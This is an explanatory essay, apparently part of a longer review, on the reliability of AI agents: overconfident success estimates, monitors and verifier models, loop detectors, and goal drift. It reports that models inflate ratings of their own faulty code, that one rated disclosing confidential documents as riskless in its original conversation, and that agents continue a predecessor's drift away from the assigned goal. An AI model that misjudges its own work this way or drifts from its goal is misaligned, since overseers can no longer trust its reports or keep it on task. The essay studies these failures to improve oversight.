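Agents usually expect to succeed far more often than they do. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, found that some agents predicted a success rate of 77% but succeeded on 22% of tasks. *Last Step Matters* (2026) measured agents' confidence during long tasks. Their average confidence fell from 77% at the halfway point to 65% by the end, but they succeeded on only 31% of the tasks.

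Overconfident estimates can still be useful for ranking tasks by risk. Suppose an agent reports 90% confidence on tasks it completes 60% of the time, and 70% on tasks it completes 20% of the time. Both figures are too high, but they correctly show which tasks are riskier. An engineer could use past results to replace 90 with 60 and 70 with 20. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests in which stated confidence worked as a ranking but not as a probability.

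That paper calls the overconfidence a structural bias, arguing that an agent already committed to an action has an incentive to justify it. Other results suggest that the agent has useful evidence but reports it badly. In Kaddour and colleagues' experiments, agents tended to distinguish successes from failures better before starting a task than when reviewing the finished work, although the difference wasn't always significant. Asking them to look for bugs gave the best-calibrated estimates.

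Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026), in *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, used a simple statistical model to estimate an agent's chance of success from its whole record. On eight benchmarks, the model's estimates were better calibrated than those of the methods they compared it with. The record therefore contained information that the agent's own estimate didn't reflect.

This looks more like a limit of training than of structure. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) points out that earlier work had trained models to state their confidence in single answers, but not to predict whether a long task would succeed. *Last Step Matters* found that early confidence poorly predicted which tasks would fail. Better training may not fully change that, because an agent halfway through a task also lacks information about the difficulties to come.

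### Using a separate model as the monitor

Developers often have a model review code it wrote. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins et al., 2026) tested how the arrangement of the conversation affects such reviews. In one condition, the model rated its code in the same conversation where it had written it. In another, the user gave it the code in a new conversation. The study covered ten models, including GPT-5 and several Claude models, across tasks such as fixing software and handling confidential emails.

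For code, the measure was the chance that a randomly chosen working fix gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one. This was 99% when the model rated its code in a new conversation, 89% when it rated the code in the same reply it wrote it in, and 92% when it did so in a later reply in the same conversation. The drop came mainly from inflated ratings of faulty code. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of disclosing confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation and 0 in the original one.

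The reviewer can therefore be the same model, as long as it starts afresh. Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model it had written the code had little effect. For written text, however, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found that all ten judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, gave higher ratings to text labelled as their own than to text labelled as another model's. A harness can avoid this bias by leaving the labels out.

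Like Tsui's blind spot, this bias depends on whether a mistake appears in the model's own part of the conversation. Reasoning models had almost none of Tsui's blind spot, but Khullar and colleagues found that giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias. The bias is therefore a better candidate for a structural limit than the blind spot is. Here the structure includes how the conversation is arranged, which an engineer can change without retraining the model.

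A fresh conversation doesn't give the model any new knowledge. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested how much a different model adds, using 37 models and nine sets of problems. One model, the solver, keeps proposing answers until another, the verifier, accepts one. The verifier's gain is

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

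Suppose 60 of a solver's 100 answers are right. If a verifier accepts all 60 and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, 75% of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 15 percentage points. If it accepts all 60 and 36 of the wrong ones, the gain is only 2.5 points, so a verifier that accepts every right answer can still be of little use.

Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from models in a different family. The more a verifier's solutions resembled the solver's, the more often it accepted wrong answers. Lu and colleagues counted the versions of a model before and after post-training as separate families, however, so models from different families could come from the same developer.

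Training in reasoning made models better at checking answers from other model families but reduced the gain from checking their own. One likely reason is that these models already check their work while solving a problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of Qwen3's outputs and 73% of DeepSeek's, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. The model has already missed the remaining errors in its own checks, so it is unlikely to catch them on another pass.

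Models from different developers can still share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. With four options, two models that picked wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and between more accurate models. A related 2025 measure by Goel and colleagues accounts for the probabilities that models assign to their answers.

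Two models can agree on a wrong answer without having learned the same mistake, because one wrong option may be more plausible than the others. The effect on monitoring is the same either way, as it was when independently written programs failed on the same difficult inputs. Lu and colleagues found that better models may make better verifiers, but the errors they miss may increasingly be ones they all make.

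Adding copies of one model helps less than adding different models. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to GSM8K. After two rounds and nine responses, the copies reached 83.0% accuracy, while a majority vote over nine separate answers reached 88.2%. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) has models from different families each solve a problem once without seeing one another's work. Their wrong answers tend to differ, so their agreement is better evidence that an answer is right than agreement among one model's repeated answers, which may all contain the same mistake.

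A separate model helps when it has information or abilities that the original lacks. Newer models still need one, since they gain even less than older models from rechecking their own work. When all the available models make the same mistake, only another source, such as a software test or a person, can reveal it.

### Breaking out of loops

An engineer can easily stop an agent from repeating itself, but this may not help it finish its task. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested several remedies on an agent built on a very small language model (half a billion parameters). Banning repeated tool calls nearly eliminated the loops but didn't raise the success rate. Adding an instruction raised the success rate by 17 points (uncertainty range 4 to 33), although the agent repeated itself as much as before.

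Like Mick Ashby's veto, a ban removes a bad response without supplying a good one. The ban let the agent use its steps for something else, but it often had no better action to take. In 18% of its actions, for example, it wrote ordinary prose where the harness required a tool call.

*Stop Going in Circles* (2026) describes a system in which an agent called Jev acts by itself until it falls into a loop, and then the language model GLM-5.3 takes over for up to two actions. Without help, Jev got stuck in a loop and used up its 100 steps on 61 tasks in the MapReader test. To find out whether the timing of the help mattered, the researchers compared this system with one that called GLM-5.3 at random moments for about the same total number of actions.

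Calling for help when a loop appeared raised success by 25 points on MapReader and 11 on TextWorld, a text-based game environment, and cut the average number of actions by 50% and 34%, respectively. This is good evidence that a monitor can improve performance on long tasks, because extra help alone can't explain the difference. But the results don't isolate the effect of timing, since GLM-5.3 could take two actions in a row after a loop but only one after a random call. The differences were smaller in a third environment, ALFWorld, where the amounts of help also didn't match closely enough for a fair comparison.

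A detector that checks whether an agent is stuck in a loop can be too sensitive. *CANDID* (2026) adds one to agents that operate a desktop computer. Without the detector or the system's other controls, the agents completed 32.8% of tasks. When the detector treated two similar actions as a loop, they completed only 33.0%, probably because it interrupted useful repetition, such as clicking the same button twice to move forward two pages. Less sensitive settings did better.

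*Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026) found that an agent succeeded less often in conditions where it looped more (a correlation of −0.69). This does not show that looping causes failure, since being stuck on a hard problem could cause both. The study also found that moderate noise in the agent's observations went with fewer loops and more success, which fits the idea that random variation can break a repeating pattern.

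Newer models may need different detectors. In *Beyond Clumsy Agentic Tool Calling* (2026), the programming model Qwen3-Coder-Plus never repeated exactly the same action when it ran without interventions, so a detector for identical actions would have caught nothing in those runs. Overall, prompts triggered by detectors moderately reduced looping in the study. The clearest change came with detectors that looked for similar actions rather than exact repeats.

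An agent stuck in a loop has usually received the error message that should have stopped it, so a lack of feedback is not the main cause. A very small model is limited mainly by its ability, which depends on both its size and its training. A loop detector can help such a model by calling in something more capable, but the improvement comes partly from that helper.

### Keeping to the original goal

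Agents can also drift gradually from the goal they received. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) found some drift in every agent it tested, especially in long tasks that required the agent to adapt and pressured it to abandon its goal. This seemed to happen partly because agents increasingly continued the patterns in the record of a task as that record grew.

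More recent agents better resist direct pressure to change their goals. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), agents managed a simulated hedge fund with the goal of maximising profit. Recent models held to that goal well even when the researchers pushed them to change it. But when they took over from a weaker agent whose record showed it drifting from the goal, they often continued the drift instead of correcting it.

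These agents had their goal, so a lack of information doesn't explain the drift. Newer training seems to have reduced one cause, but agents still tend to continue whatever their context contains. That tendency may be partly structural, because each action a language model takes depends on its context, though further training might weaken it. An engineer who hands a task from one agent to another could pass on the original goal and the current state of the work without the full record of earlier actions. It is plausible that this would reduce drift, because starting a new conversation improved judgement in Khullar and colleagues' study too, but they didn't test it for goal drift.

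There is much less evidence for the periodic goal reminders and compulsory re-planning that Wang and colleagues recommend. The loop experiments show that an intervention at the right moment can help, but not that repeating the specification every 20 to 50 steps would. A fair test would run the same agent on the same tasks with the reminder, without it, and with an unrelated text of the same length at the same points. If the unrelated text worked just as well, the benefit would come from interrupting the pattern in the context rather than from the reminder's content.
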